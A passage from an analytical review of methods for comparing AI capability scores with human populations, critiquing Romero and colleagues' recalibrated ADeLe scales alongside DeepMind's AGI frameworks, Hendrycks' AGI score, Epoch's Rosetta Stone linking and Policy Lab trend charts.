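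Brant and colleagues corrected much of the models' optimistic bias by adding a constant to every rating. For OpenAI's o3, this cut the typical error from 3.5 points to 1.8. But they had to calculate the constant from real students' results, and no such results are available for a world estimate.

When models simulated survey respondents in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), their answers varied less than people's, and their errors were largest on many of the same questions as the errors of a predictor that used only the average answer. A long demographic description of a population may therefore influence a model less than its general idea of how people respond.

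The approach could still work, because correcting a known rate is easier than guessing one from nothing. On ICAR, the models improved on the rate they were given. But the ENEM results give little reason to trust the size of the correction when the new population is very different from the old one.

### Bias and the decision to include everyone

Romero and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that their models have Western and English-speaking biases and that a supposedly universal scale could make one culture's schooling the standard of difficulty. They also note that India and China weigh heavily in a world average, so the scale may not reflect small countries or minorities. They reply that every choice of data involves some bias, that existing human baselines are narrower still, and that other researchers can evaluate and improve their extrapolations. These are fair reasons to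 publish the method but less convincing reasons to trust the current estimates, because researchers can't check an extrapolation where nobody has been tested, and a model's biases are likely to matter most there.

One objection is that a world population includes babies and people with dementia. The researchers reply that they need the world population only to fix the scale. Once the scale exists, anyone can place a narrower group on it. Educated PISA students, for example, might be above the world average in monitoring their own thinking and below it in everyday knowledge.

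This works for people who would fail every item. If a quarter of humanity is too young or too ill to take any written test, including them multiplies every success rate by 0.75 and raises every level by 0.12, so the distances between items stay the same. But a ten-year-old can add two-digit numbers and can't calculate Bernard's walking speed, so including ten-year-olds makes the second item harder relative to the first. Forgetting has a similar effect, since adults are more likely to forget algebra than addition. To place the two items correctly, the language model would need accurate estimates of how many people of each age can do each task.

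## Whether one level means the same for different abilities

Each of the roughly 800 items from the human tests now has a demand level from the rubrics and an estimated world success rate. Comparing the two tests the tenfold rule, under which each level is ten times rarer than the last. If the rule holds for every ability, a model at level 4 in both knowledge and attention is equally exceptional in each. If the factor differs between abilities, level 4 can be rarer in one than in the other, and a profile of levels can't show where a system is strongest relative to people.

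### Fitting a base to each ability

Romero and colleagues first convert each item's estimated success rate p into a level, L = −log10(p/√10), which is the √B formula with B = 10. They call this the empirical level, although p is a language model's estimate. Under the tenfold rule, this estimated level should rise by one whenever the rubric level rises by one.

For each ability, they keep only the items on which no other demand is rated higher. They group these items by rubric level, from 1 to 5, and average the estimated levels in each group, so that the many easy items don't outweigh the few hard ones. They then fit a straight line through the averages and set the base B to 10^m, where m is the slope. For example, if the averages at rubric levels 1, 2 and 3 were 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6, the slope would be 0.7 and the base about 5.

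The researchers merge the 18 scales into ten groups, so that the five kinds of knowledge share one base. The table gives their results for nine of the groups. R² is the share of the variation in the averages that the line accounts for. The last column is the base raised to the fourth power, because there are four steps from level 1 to level 5.

| Scale | Slope | Base | R² | Fall in success rate from level 1 to level 5 |
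|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.50 | 31.95 | 0.65 | 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention | 1.24 | 17.19 | 0.86 | 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 0.83 | 6.70 | 0.64 | 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 0.71 | 5.08 | 0.77 | 670-fold |
| Conceptualisation (forming new concepts and abstractions) | 0.50 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 100-fold |
| Atypicality | 0.48 | 2.99 | 0.12 | 80-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.24 | 1.74 | 0.57 | 9-fold |
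| Comprehension and expression | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.43 | 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 2.5-fold |
| *Tenfold rule* | *1.00* | *10* | | *10,000-fold* |

If these bases are right, reaching the same level can be far rarer on one scale than on another. Suppose that 35% of people can answer a level-1 item on each scale. At level 5, about one person in three million could answer the Volume item, while 14% could still answer the spatial one.

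The scales also have different starting points. The fitted lines have an intercept, which the base leaves out, and the slope and intercept together imply a success rate for every level.

| Scale | Implied success rate at level 1 | Implied success rate at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 35% | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Attention | 13% | 1 in 710,000 |
| Knowledge | 10% | 1 in 7,100 |
| Conceptualisation | 54% | 1 in 190 |
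| Spatial reasoning | 2.8% | 1 in 90 |

At level 1, the spatial item is harder, with a success rate one-thirteenth that of the Volume item. By level 5, success on the Volume item is about 32,000 times rarer than success on the spatial item.

Some of these starting points are hard to believe. Level 1 on most of the knowledge scales covers what people learn in elementary school, and far more than one person in ten has attended one. The language models may have underestimated all the success rates for the world population. Averaging levels also lowers the implied success rate. For example, two items with success rates of 50% and 0.5% have an average level that corresponds to 5%, although people would get about 25% of the answers right.

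### The bases that the researchers would leave alone

Romero and colleagues treat bases between 3 and 10 as consistent with the original scheme and see no reason to change them. For Knowledge, however, the fitted base is 5.1, and over four levels the difference between 5.1 and 10 grows to a factor of 15. If 10% of people can answer a level-1 item, the number worldwide who can answer a level-5 item is 80,000 under the tenfold rule and 1.2 million under the fitted base. Zhou and colleagues devised the tenfold rule for Knowledge, using statistics on schooling. For Conceptualisation, the rule overstates the fall in the success rate by a factor of 100.

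The researchers give different advice in the caption to their plot of the bases. They note that many bases are smaller than 10 and suggest applying the calibration whenever someone compares levels on different abilities. This advice is better because the purpose of the exercise was to compare abilities.

One could defend leaving Knowledge at base 10 because the fitted base is so uncertain. The paper gives no margins of error, but the slope and R² allow approximate ones to be calculated. If the Knowledge line is fitted to five averages, its slope of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.22. With so few points, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors in each direction, so the slope could be from just above 0 to 1.4, and the base from just above 1 to 26. That range includes a tenfold drop per level and barely excludes no drop at all.

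The same calculation gives a base between 2 and 140 for Attention and between 0.3 and 3,300 for Volume, so neither is clearly steeper than the tenfold rule. The intervals for the shallow scales all fall below ten. Their upper ends are 1.7 for spatial reasoning and 4.2 for both comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and the interval for Conceptualisation runs from 2.3 to 4.3. The evidence against the tenfold rule is therefore strongest for scales with a low fitted base, including one that the researchers would leave unchanged.

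These intervals are probably too narrow, because they reflect only the scatter of the averages around the line, not errors in the success rates. They would widen sharply if any scale had fewer than five averages.

Romero and colleagues also take it as validation that, after they adjust each scale by its fitted line, the averages lie along the diagonal where rubric level and estimated level agree. But any straight line lands on the diagonal once it is rescaled by its own slope and intercept. A real test would fit the bases on some of the items and check them on the rest.

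### What else could produce a steep or a flat line

The rule for selecting items requires all the other demands to be 0 or 1 on a level-1 item but lets them be anything on a level-5 item. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of two level-5 reasoning questions, one that demands level 2 or less of everything else and one that demands level 5 of everything. The second is surely harder, but the method counts both as level 5 for reasoning. If items with a high Volume rating also tend to need more knowledge and more attention, some of the steepness attributed to Volume is due to those other demands.

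Merging scales could also distort the levels. The researchers use a harmonic mean for groups that contain several scales, which stays close to the lowest value. If they apply it to the ratings, an item at level 4 for medicine and level 1 for the other four kinds of knowledge would have a Knowledge level of 1.2. Specialist questions would then be grouped with elementary ones, which would make level 1 look harder than it is and flatten the line.

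For Volume, there is little reason to expect a constant base. Apart from the lowest levels, each level on this scale means ten times as much working time. If a person gets 99% of steps right and any mistake spoils the answer, going from 10 steps to 100 cuts the success rate by a factor of 2.5, and going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of about 8,500. People do check their work, so the real decline is gentler, but the factor needn't be the same from one level to the next.

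The million-fold drop also goes well beyond the data. A level-5 Volume task would take a competent person at least 16 hours, according to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*. No question in PISA, TIMSS or the short reasoning tests takes nearly that long, so the level-5 figure is an extrapolation from short questions.

The low base for spatial reasoning may come from the choice of items, since leaving out questions with pictures removes much of what usually makes spatial problems hard. Guessing on multiple-choice questions also pushes a base towards 1. The same could apply to comprehension, so a flat line doesn't prove the rubric is at fault.

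Understanding other minds is missing from the table because its slope was negative, meaning that items rated as demanding more of this ability had higher estimated success rates. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having the fewest examples at levels 3 and 4, and they are probably right that the sample is too small to trust. But a rubric that ranks items in the wrong order would produce the same result. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the suggested level for the Sally–Anne test, a task for young children, is 4.

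### How errors in the success rates change a base

If a language model's estimates halved every success rate, each item would move up by the same 0.3 of a level, and the slope, and therefore the base, would not change. A proportional error that grows or shrinks with difficulty does change the base. Suppose that the true rates at levels 1 and 3 are 50% and 5%, which gives a base of 3.2. A model that estimated 40% and 1% would give a base of 6.3. The error at level 1 is larger in percentage points, but the four-point error at level 3 causes most of the change in the base.

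The validation tests measured errors in percentage points, which are a poor guide to errors in level. An average error of three points, the best result on ICAR, hardly matters for an item that half the world can answer. For an item with a true rate of 0.1%, an estimate of 3.1% would lower the level by 1.5. Small errors therefore distort the upper levels most, and those levels have the most influence on a slope.

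The five language models gave widely different estimates for the world population, but the paper reports only one base per scale. Fitting the GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 estimates separately would show whether Attention stays steep and spatial reasoning stays flat when a different model makes the estimates. This would take almost no extra work, since the estimates already exist.

### The claim that knowledge is AI's strongest ability

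In their introduction's list of contributions, Romero and colleagues say that once the scales are commensurate, current AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This would be the first substantive finding from a population-referenced scale, but the results and tables in the April 2026 version do not report any model's levels on the recalibrated scales.

The bases can't establish the claim alone, because no AI system's answers went into them. The lines show an estimate of how many people would succeed. The paper blurs this when it explains the steepness of Volume by what is hard "for a transformer model", and when it describes a high base as rapid growth in model errors.

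Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 in the natural sciences. On the fitted Knowledge line, about one person in 2,300 can answer items at that level. An Attention level of 3.0 and a metacognition level of 4.0 are equally rare, so Llama's knowledge would outrank these two abilities only if the model scored below those levels. Its knowledge would outrank abilities on the flat scales much more easily. On the spatial line, one person in 90 can answer even a level-5 item.

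The claim is harder to sustain for stronger models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which covers 21 language models, reports that at least one has passed level 5 on every scale. On the fitted lines, level 5 in Attention is as rare as level 7.8 in knowledge. The AI battery has no items rated above 5, so an ability level of 7.8 would be an extrapolation from easier questions.

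The printed figures therefore suggest that AI knowledge ranks above spatial reasoning and comprehension but below attention, at least for a model with similar levels on all of them. The Attention base is too uncertain for these figures to refute the claim. But the claim has no support that readers can check until someone publishes the models' recalibrated levels with margins of error.

### What a new base can repair

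Recalibration multiplies a system's level by the slope and adds the intercept. If the fitted lines are sound, this puts the levels into a common unit, so equal results mean equal rarity. Recalibration then corrects the most misleading feature of the original profiles, in which a 5 in spatial reasoning looks as impressive as a 5 in attention.

Rescaling can't add information that the rubric levels lack. Levels 1 to 5 in spatial reasoning become 2.05 to 2.45 after conversion, so the whole rubric covers less than half of one tenfold step. The rubric would not help distinguish a system that matches one person in a hundred from one that matches one in a million. Romero and colleagues therefore propose moving some existing levels down and finding harder items for new levels 4 and 5.

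Volume and Attention need the opposite treatment. One level of Volume corresponds to 1.5 tenfold steps, so the implied success rate drops from 1.1% at level 2 to 0.035% at level 3. A rubric with only whole levels has no level for an item that 0.2% of people can answer. The researchers suggest moving some levels up and filling the gaps, which would require new descriptions and examples and another check that raters agree on them. The scale for understanding other minds needs more items before anyone can choose between a new base and a new rubric.

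Researchers could also find out how much of the variation between scales comes from the language models' estimates of success rates in the world population. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls those estimates "too fragile for now" and instead uses 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, with the students' real international success rates. Bases fitted to such rates would describe only those students, but if Attention were still much steeper than spatial reasoning, extrapolation to the world population could not explain the difference.

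## Other proposals for setting AI results against human groups

The main alternatives to Romero and colleagues' scale are to test people directly, to set pass marks that a capable adult should reach, and to collect scores that people have already earned on AI benchmarks. None of them relies on a language model to estimate how the world's population would perform. The comparison group also differs between proposals, so the same AI system can be above human level in one and below it in another.

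### Testing a representative sample of adults

Google DeepMind has proposed the most direct method. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes how to judge whether a system is approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means matching people across the full range of mental tasks. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

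The procedure has three stages. The system first takes a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and range from easy to very hard for people. Evaluators should keep them private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education takes the same tasks. Finally, the evaluators give every person and system one score per faculty and calculate the percentage of the sample that each system outperforms.

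Each system therefore gets a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, such as the 80th in reasoning and the 15th in learning. The researchers consider a score below the median in any faculty a significant weakness, likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations. They say a system above the median in all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample.

Few people would pass that test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated in people, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in eleven would pass. A system below the median in one faculty could still have a better profile than most people, so "above the median in everything" is a poor definition of human-level, though it may be a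 good definition of AGI.

The highest profile the researchers discuss is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The sample's maximum is also a poor estimate of the best performance by anyone alive, since on average about one person in a thousand is better than the best of a random sample of 1,000. A percentile scale stops at its best participant, so it can't distinguish a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample from one that beats them by a wide margin.

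The researchers want to test a whole system, including any tools built into it, and to give people the same tools. But if a test of memory for historical events allows internet searches, it measures searching instead of memory. They leave the choice of tools to be decided for each test.

The March 2026 paper reports no human results, and its profiles compare hypothetical systems with a hypothetical sample. The researchers also found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. When Google announced the framework, it opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four abilities and of executive functions. Entrants could try their tests on leading AI models. However good the winning tests are, they would still need to be given to a representative human sample, as would any tests that later replaced them.

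### Percentiles of people who have the skill

An earlier Google DeepMind proposal also uses percentiles but compares systems with more selective groups. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None (for example, calculator software) |
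| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

The fourth level was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision. "Skilled adults" are those who have the skill in question, so evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This keeps a system from rating highly just for outwriting people who don't know the language, but the reference population then changes with every task.

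As a result, the same level can be much rarer for one skill than for another. Suppose that one person in ten has one skill, one in 10,000 has another, and nobody else can do either task. A system at the median of the skilled group is "Competent" in both cases. In the first, 5% of all people do at least as well, which is 1.3 on the scale L = −log_10(p). In the second, 0.005% do, which is 4.3. The "Competent" level doesn't show which ability is rarer among people in general, though this may not matter to someone choosing between the system and a trained professional.

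It is also hard to decide who belongs in the skilled group. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it makes better images than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and it would have to do at least as well as 90% of them.

It is easiest to show that a system is "superhuman" in areas where people already compete. Morris and colleagues place Stockfish and AlphaZero, among other systems, at this level. Both play chess, and the strongest human chess players are well known. For attention or common sense, nobody knows who the best people are, and no sample could show that a system outperforms all of them.

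The scheme has only two values for the range of tasks, narrow and general. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of September 2023 "Emerging" overall, although the models were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their criticism is reasonable, because the scheme has no rating for a system that performs well on a third of all tasks, which is too many to be narrow and too few to be general.

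Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks to use or what proportion of them a system must pass, though they expected the proportion to be very high but below 100%. They proposed no benchmark, partly because they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to help design one. Their paper therefore defines terms for results that evaluators have not yet collected.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, argues that this gap invites abuse. Performance is only as general as the tasks tested, and the party making the claim usually chooses them. It adds that such definitions have never required a system to face a task its designers did not anticipate. That describes practice fairly, but both Google DeepMind proposals include a remedy. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding new tasks, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*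 calls for private tasks and outside checks. The remedy will work only if a system's developer doesn't control the list of tasks.

### Pass marks for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of data on how test results correlate. Ten domains each contribute up to 10% of a total "AGI score": general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, and speed.

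The percentages are the points a model earns out of 100 by passing tests, not the share of people it outperforms. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%, and its 2023 predecessor GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing long-term memories.

The tests have fixed pass marks. In science, a system can earn one point each for chemistry, physics and biology, up to a maximum of two. To earn a point, it must get the top grade, 5, on the relevant Advanced Placement exams, which American students take after university-level courses at school. Common sense is worth two points and requires more than 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and more than 80% on a test of commonsense morality.

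These marks do not represent a consistent human level. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among exam takers, all of whom had chosen an advanced course. Most well-educated adults would probably miss that mark in chemistry. On PIQA, by contrast, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a human score of 94.9%, well above the pass mark. That score comes from a majority vote of the best annotators, so individuals would do somewhat worse, but the pass mark still looks easier for people to reach in common sense than in chemistry.

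The paper acknowledges part of this problem. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not someone with a university degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100%, and knowing how far below would make GPT-5's 57% much easier to interpret. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

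The total also depends on the equal weights. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, so a test of those four domains alone would have given it 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. They warn that a system with a kind of amnesia, unable to store long-term memories, could still score 90% overall, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

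The pass marks are also upper limits, so the AGI score has no range above human level. A system that solves problems no mathematician can solve earns the same ten points for mathematics as one that just passes. The paper defines superintelligence separately, as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains, but the AGI score can't show how close a system is to that.

Anyone can apply the definition without recruiting people, which is a practical advantage. Graders follow task descriptions and can use the best tests available at the time. Because the descriptions vary in precision, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that graders may reach different totals.

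The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) also use written descriptions. They consist of nine scales, for abilities such as language, problem solving and social interaction, each with five levels leading up to full human equivalence. Like the AGI score, these scales are criterion-referenced, and they show how far a system falls short of people more readily than how far it exceeds them.

### Linking benchmarks through the models that took them

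All of these proposals need new tests or new judgements. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a way to use existing benchmark scores instead. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Their method resembles item response theory, but it treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item. Each AI model has a single capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

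score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score 31%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 79%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of all possible pairs, but the missing scores don't prevent a comparison. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 connect all three. The researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because they would add few connections. This method equates benchmarks through shared test-takers, which are missing from Romero and colleagues' link between ICAR and TIMSS.

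The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language understanding, at 0 and its slope at 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data and rescales the numbers for readability. Ho and colleagues say it isn't clear what a capability of about 2.6 means, and suggest comparing gaps between models instead. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They also relate capability to the length of task a model can complete.

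For most benchmarks, one number per model predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. But a single number can't represent differences in which benchmarks each model does unusually well or badly on. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

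The method has two other weaknesses that matter for comparisons with people. Its curve falls to zero, like the one Zhou and colleagues fitted, although Epoch AI notes in its own summary that guessing can score above zero. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, because the data are benchmark averages. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice.

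### Adding people as if they were models

The scale so far compares AI models only with one another. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the Policy Lab added human groups to the data as if each were a model. For example, crowd workers' published scores on two benchmarks became two results for a "model" called Average Human, and the fitting procedure estimated its capability.

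| Group | Who belongs to it | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and other people without specialist training | 0.55 |
| Skilled Generalist | People with advanced education in a different field | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | Specialists with doctorates, or expert professionals | 2.54 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Experts working as a team or combining their answers | 2.97 |
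| Top Performer | Elite individuals, such as a mathematics medallist | 4.53 |

On this refitted scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts at 2.54. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, which is between the experts and their committee. Both models are from 2025. "Above-human" here means above the anchor of a named group, which is clearer than claiming human level without naming a group.

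The anchors don't show how common a capability is. The first three are almost exactly one unit apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, so an expert's odds are about seven times those of the Average Human. But 2.54 can't be converted into a rarity, such as one person in a hundred or one in a million, because nobody sampled experts in proportion to their numbers. The Average Human represents crowd workers rather than humanity as a whole, and on one of the benchmarks those workers had finished secondary school and passed a set of qualifying questions.

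Very few scores support each anchor, and reviewers have found faults in the published baselines. The Average Human anchor uses results from MMLU and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The Top Performer anchor combines the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH with a top player's 90% on GeoBench, so it doesn't describe any one person.

Scores near 90% also make an anchor unstable. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 90% implies a capability 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 95% implies 2.9. If both benchmarks had that slope and the medallist and the player had each scored five percentage points higher, their anchor would have risen by about 0.75, three-quarters of the distance between an average person and a skilled generalist.

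### Why average people overtook the experts

To get the anchors in this order, the Policy Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. It considered these easy for people but hard for AI, and kept mainly technical and scientific tests, which are hard for both. ScienceQA then replaced WinoGrande as the benchmark that fixes the zero point.

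When the Policy Lab restored all eight, the Average Human rose above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert, because the formula estimates a test's difficulty from AI models' results. If the models do poorly on a commonsense test, the test counts as hard, and anyone who does well on it counts as highly capable.

Suppose, for example, that AI models find a commonsense test and a chemistry test equally hard, so both tests have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Average people have taken only the commonsense test and scored 94%, which gives them a capability of 4.75. Chemists have taken only the chemistry test and scored 70%, which gives them a capability of 2.85. The chemists get the lower capability even though they would have done at least as well as average people on the commonsense test.

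Missing data therefore causes part of the problem. To test how much, the Policy Lab assigned made-up scores of 100% to generalists and experts wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the Average Human, though the Average Human was still too high. The Policy Lab thinks the remaining error is probably also due to missing data, since it has no scores from average people on hard benchmarks.

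Complete data would probably restore the order, but one number would still not describe people adequately. Suppose that average people score 95% on the commonsense test and 27% on the chemistry test. Since the two tests are equally hard for AI models, the formula has to predict the same score on both. The closest prediction is 61%, which is wrong by 34 points each time. The chemists, with 97% and 70%, would get a prediction of 83.5% and rank higher, as they should. But the average person's capability of 2.45 would understate their common sense and overstate their chemistry.

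Removing the eight benchmarks avoids this contradiction but also leaves out much of the evidence that ordinary people do better than AI models, so the remaining comparison favours the models. The Policy Lab therefore limits its claim to technical and scientific benchmark skills. One reader objected that the claim can't be right in any broad sense, because average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab answered that the experts did take these tests and scored lower than the leading models, which does not mean that the models could do their jobs. It is now working on a version with several axes of difficulty.

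### One result under five schemes

The table sets these schemes beside that of Romero and colleagues.

| Scheme | Human data needed | Reference population | Meaning of "above-human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | A representative sample for every task | Adults with at least upper secondary education | A high percentile in each faculty; no fixed cut-off |
| Morris and colleagues | Tests of skilled adults for every task | Adults who have the skill | "Superhuman": better than 100% of people |
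| Hendrycks and colleagues | None beyond the information used to set pass marks | A well-educated adult, not sampled | None: the score stops at 100% |
| Policy Lab | Published baselines | Named groups, from crowd workers to top performers | Above the anchor of a named group |
| Romero and colleagues | Existing test results, extended by a language model | Everyone alive | No stated cut-off |

Suppose a model scores 60% on a chemistry test with written answers, where guessing earns nothing. Of adults with upper secondary education, 5% would do better. If adults with that education make up 40% of humanity and nobody else would reach 60%, then 2% of all people would do better. Of chemistry graduates, 55% would do better. The test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.5 on the Policy Lab's scale, and graders who follow Hendrycks and colleagues have set the pass mark at 55%.

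| Scheme | Position of the model | Verdict on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Outperforms 95% of the sample | Far above the median |
| Morris and colleagues | Outperforms 45% of chemistry graduates | Below "Competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Above the pass mark | Full credit |
| Policy Lab | Capability of 2.27 | Above generalists, below experts |
| Romero and colleagues | 2% of all people do better (level 1.7 in the simplest case) | Above-human if the boundary is one person in ten, but not if it is one in a thousand |

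The first two rows both use percentiles, so they disagree only because they compare the model with different people. The disagreement could disappear if evaluators counted everyone who had passed a school chemistry course as skilled, because the model might then outperform well over half of that group. Morris and colleagues' rule doesn't determine which group is the right one.

Now suppose the model improves to 85% and outperforms 92% of chemistry graduates. Morris and colleagues' rating jumps from "Emerging" to "Expert". The Policy Lab's number rises to 3.16, above the committee of experts. The percentile among adults with secondary education was already 95, so it can rise by at most five points, and the credit from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't change. Someone watching for dangerous expertise would learn most from the comparison with graduates or experts, because the other two measures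 had almost no room left to rise.

The schemes also differ in how they treat a serious weakness. A system might reach the 95th percentile of educated adults in nine faculties but only the 5th in learning, because it can't retain anything new. The profile in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would show this failure. Under the AGI score, a system with no long-term memory storage could still reach 90%. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, but they require a given level of performance only on "most" tasks and leave open whether any task is compulsory, so it's unclear whether the weakness would disqualify the system. On the Policy Lab's scale, one weak result among some thirty benchmarks would barely change the single overall score. If the learning test was easy for people and hard for AI, the Policy Lab's filter would remove it before the score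 was calculated.

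## Whether such scales can track progress over time

A scale that places a system correctly today can still misrepresent progress, because a level 4 measured in 2024 may not mean the same as a level 4 measured in 2026. The best evidence comes from groups that have applied one scale to many models released over several years.

### Twenty-one models on the ADeLe scales

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the ADeLe profiles of 21 language models to plot each model's levels against its release date. It merged the 18 scales into ten groups and fitted a straight line in each group to the frontier models only. A model counted as frontier in a group if it scored at least as high there as every model released on or before the same date.

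Suppose four models, released one after another, score 3.0, 3.6, 3.4 and 4.1. The first, second and fourth make up the frontier because each scored higher than every model before it. This is a sensible way to measure what the best available system can do, but a frontier defined like this can never fall, and it favours models that score too high by chance. If the second model's true level was 3.3 and measurement error added the other 0.3, it would still keep the better third model off the frontier. The Policy Lab's 95% intervals around its lines leave out the uncertainty in each model's score.

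Straight lines fitted well in every group except attention. In all ten groups, the fitted line and at least one model had passed level 5, and no group showed a plateau.

A straight line means different things on different scales. Above the lowest levels of Volume, each level stands for ten times as much working time as the one before, so a steady rise means exponential growth in the length of task that models can handle. The other rubrics have no such unit, so a straight line on them shows only that models moved through the written descriptions at a regular pace. Because the fitted bases differ so much between abilities, two lines with the same slope could represent very different progress relative to people.

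An advantage of the ADeLe scales for tracking progress is that adding a new model does not change older models' levels, because an item's level depends on its text. However, the data included no Claude models, so the real frontier may have been higher at some dates. The data also covered only text questions, which the models answered without tools.

### When models passed good 13-to-14-year-olds

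The Policy Lab judged the world-population estimates too fragile, so it used students' real success rates on 183 TIMSS questions to put people on the same charts. Because it had no individual students' answers, it created a hypothetical student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real students got right and fails all the harder ones. A calculation very similar to the one for AI models turns these results into an ability level, shown on the chart as a horizontal line. A second hypothetical student represents the median. The method produced usable lines for seven of the ten groups. Two of the others had too little data, and the result for the third was too unstable.

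In all seven groups, models crossed the higher line between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The Policy Lab describes that line as roughly a student in the top 20%, but the hypothetical student it represents is probably better than that. Real students sometimes miss questions within their ability. If luck varies as much from question to question as ability varies between students, only about the top 12% of students have at least an even chance of answering a question that 20% answer correctly. Guessing raises the line further, because on most four-option questions more than 20% of students would be right by blind guessing alone. Both effects suggest that models overtook real top-20% students somewhat earlier than the chart indicates.

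A bigger uncertainty is that the students and the models answered different questions. Only the demand ratings connect the TIMSS questions to the AI battery, so the crossing dates depend on a level-3 school question being as hard as a level-3 benchmark item. Giving the 183 questions to those of the 21 models that are still available would be an inexpensive way to test this.

### Readings beyond the hardest items

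The battery stops at level 5, so the strongest models' levels depend on how reliably they answer questions well below their limits, as the Policy Lab acknowledges.

Small changes in reliability then produce large changes in level. Suppose a model answers 90% of level-4 items and 80% of level-5 items correctly. An S-shaped curve through those two points, without the artificial point at level 20, falls to 50% success at level 6.7. If the model had answered 84% of the level-5 items correctly, the curve would fall to 50% at level 8.1. A difference of four percentage points, which could result from a few faulty answer keys, would therefore add 1.4 levels.

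The charts are good evidence that models passed level 5, but poor evidence of how far past it they have gone or whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

### Human working time as a unit

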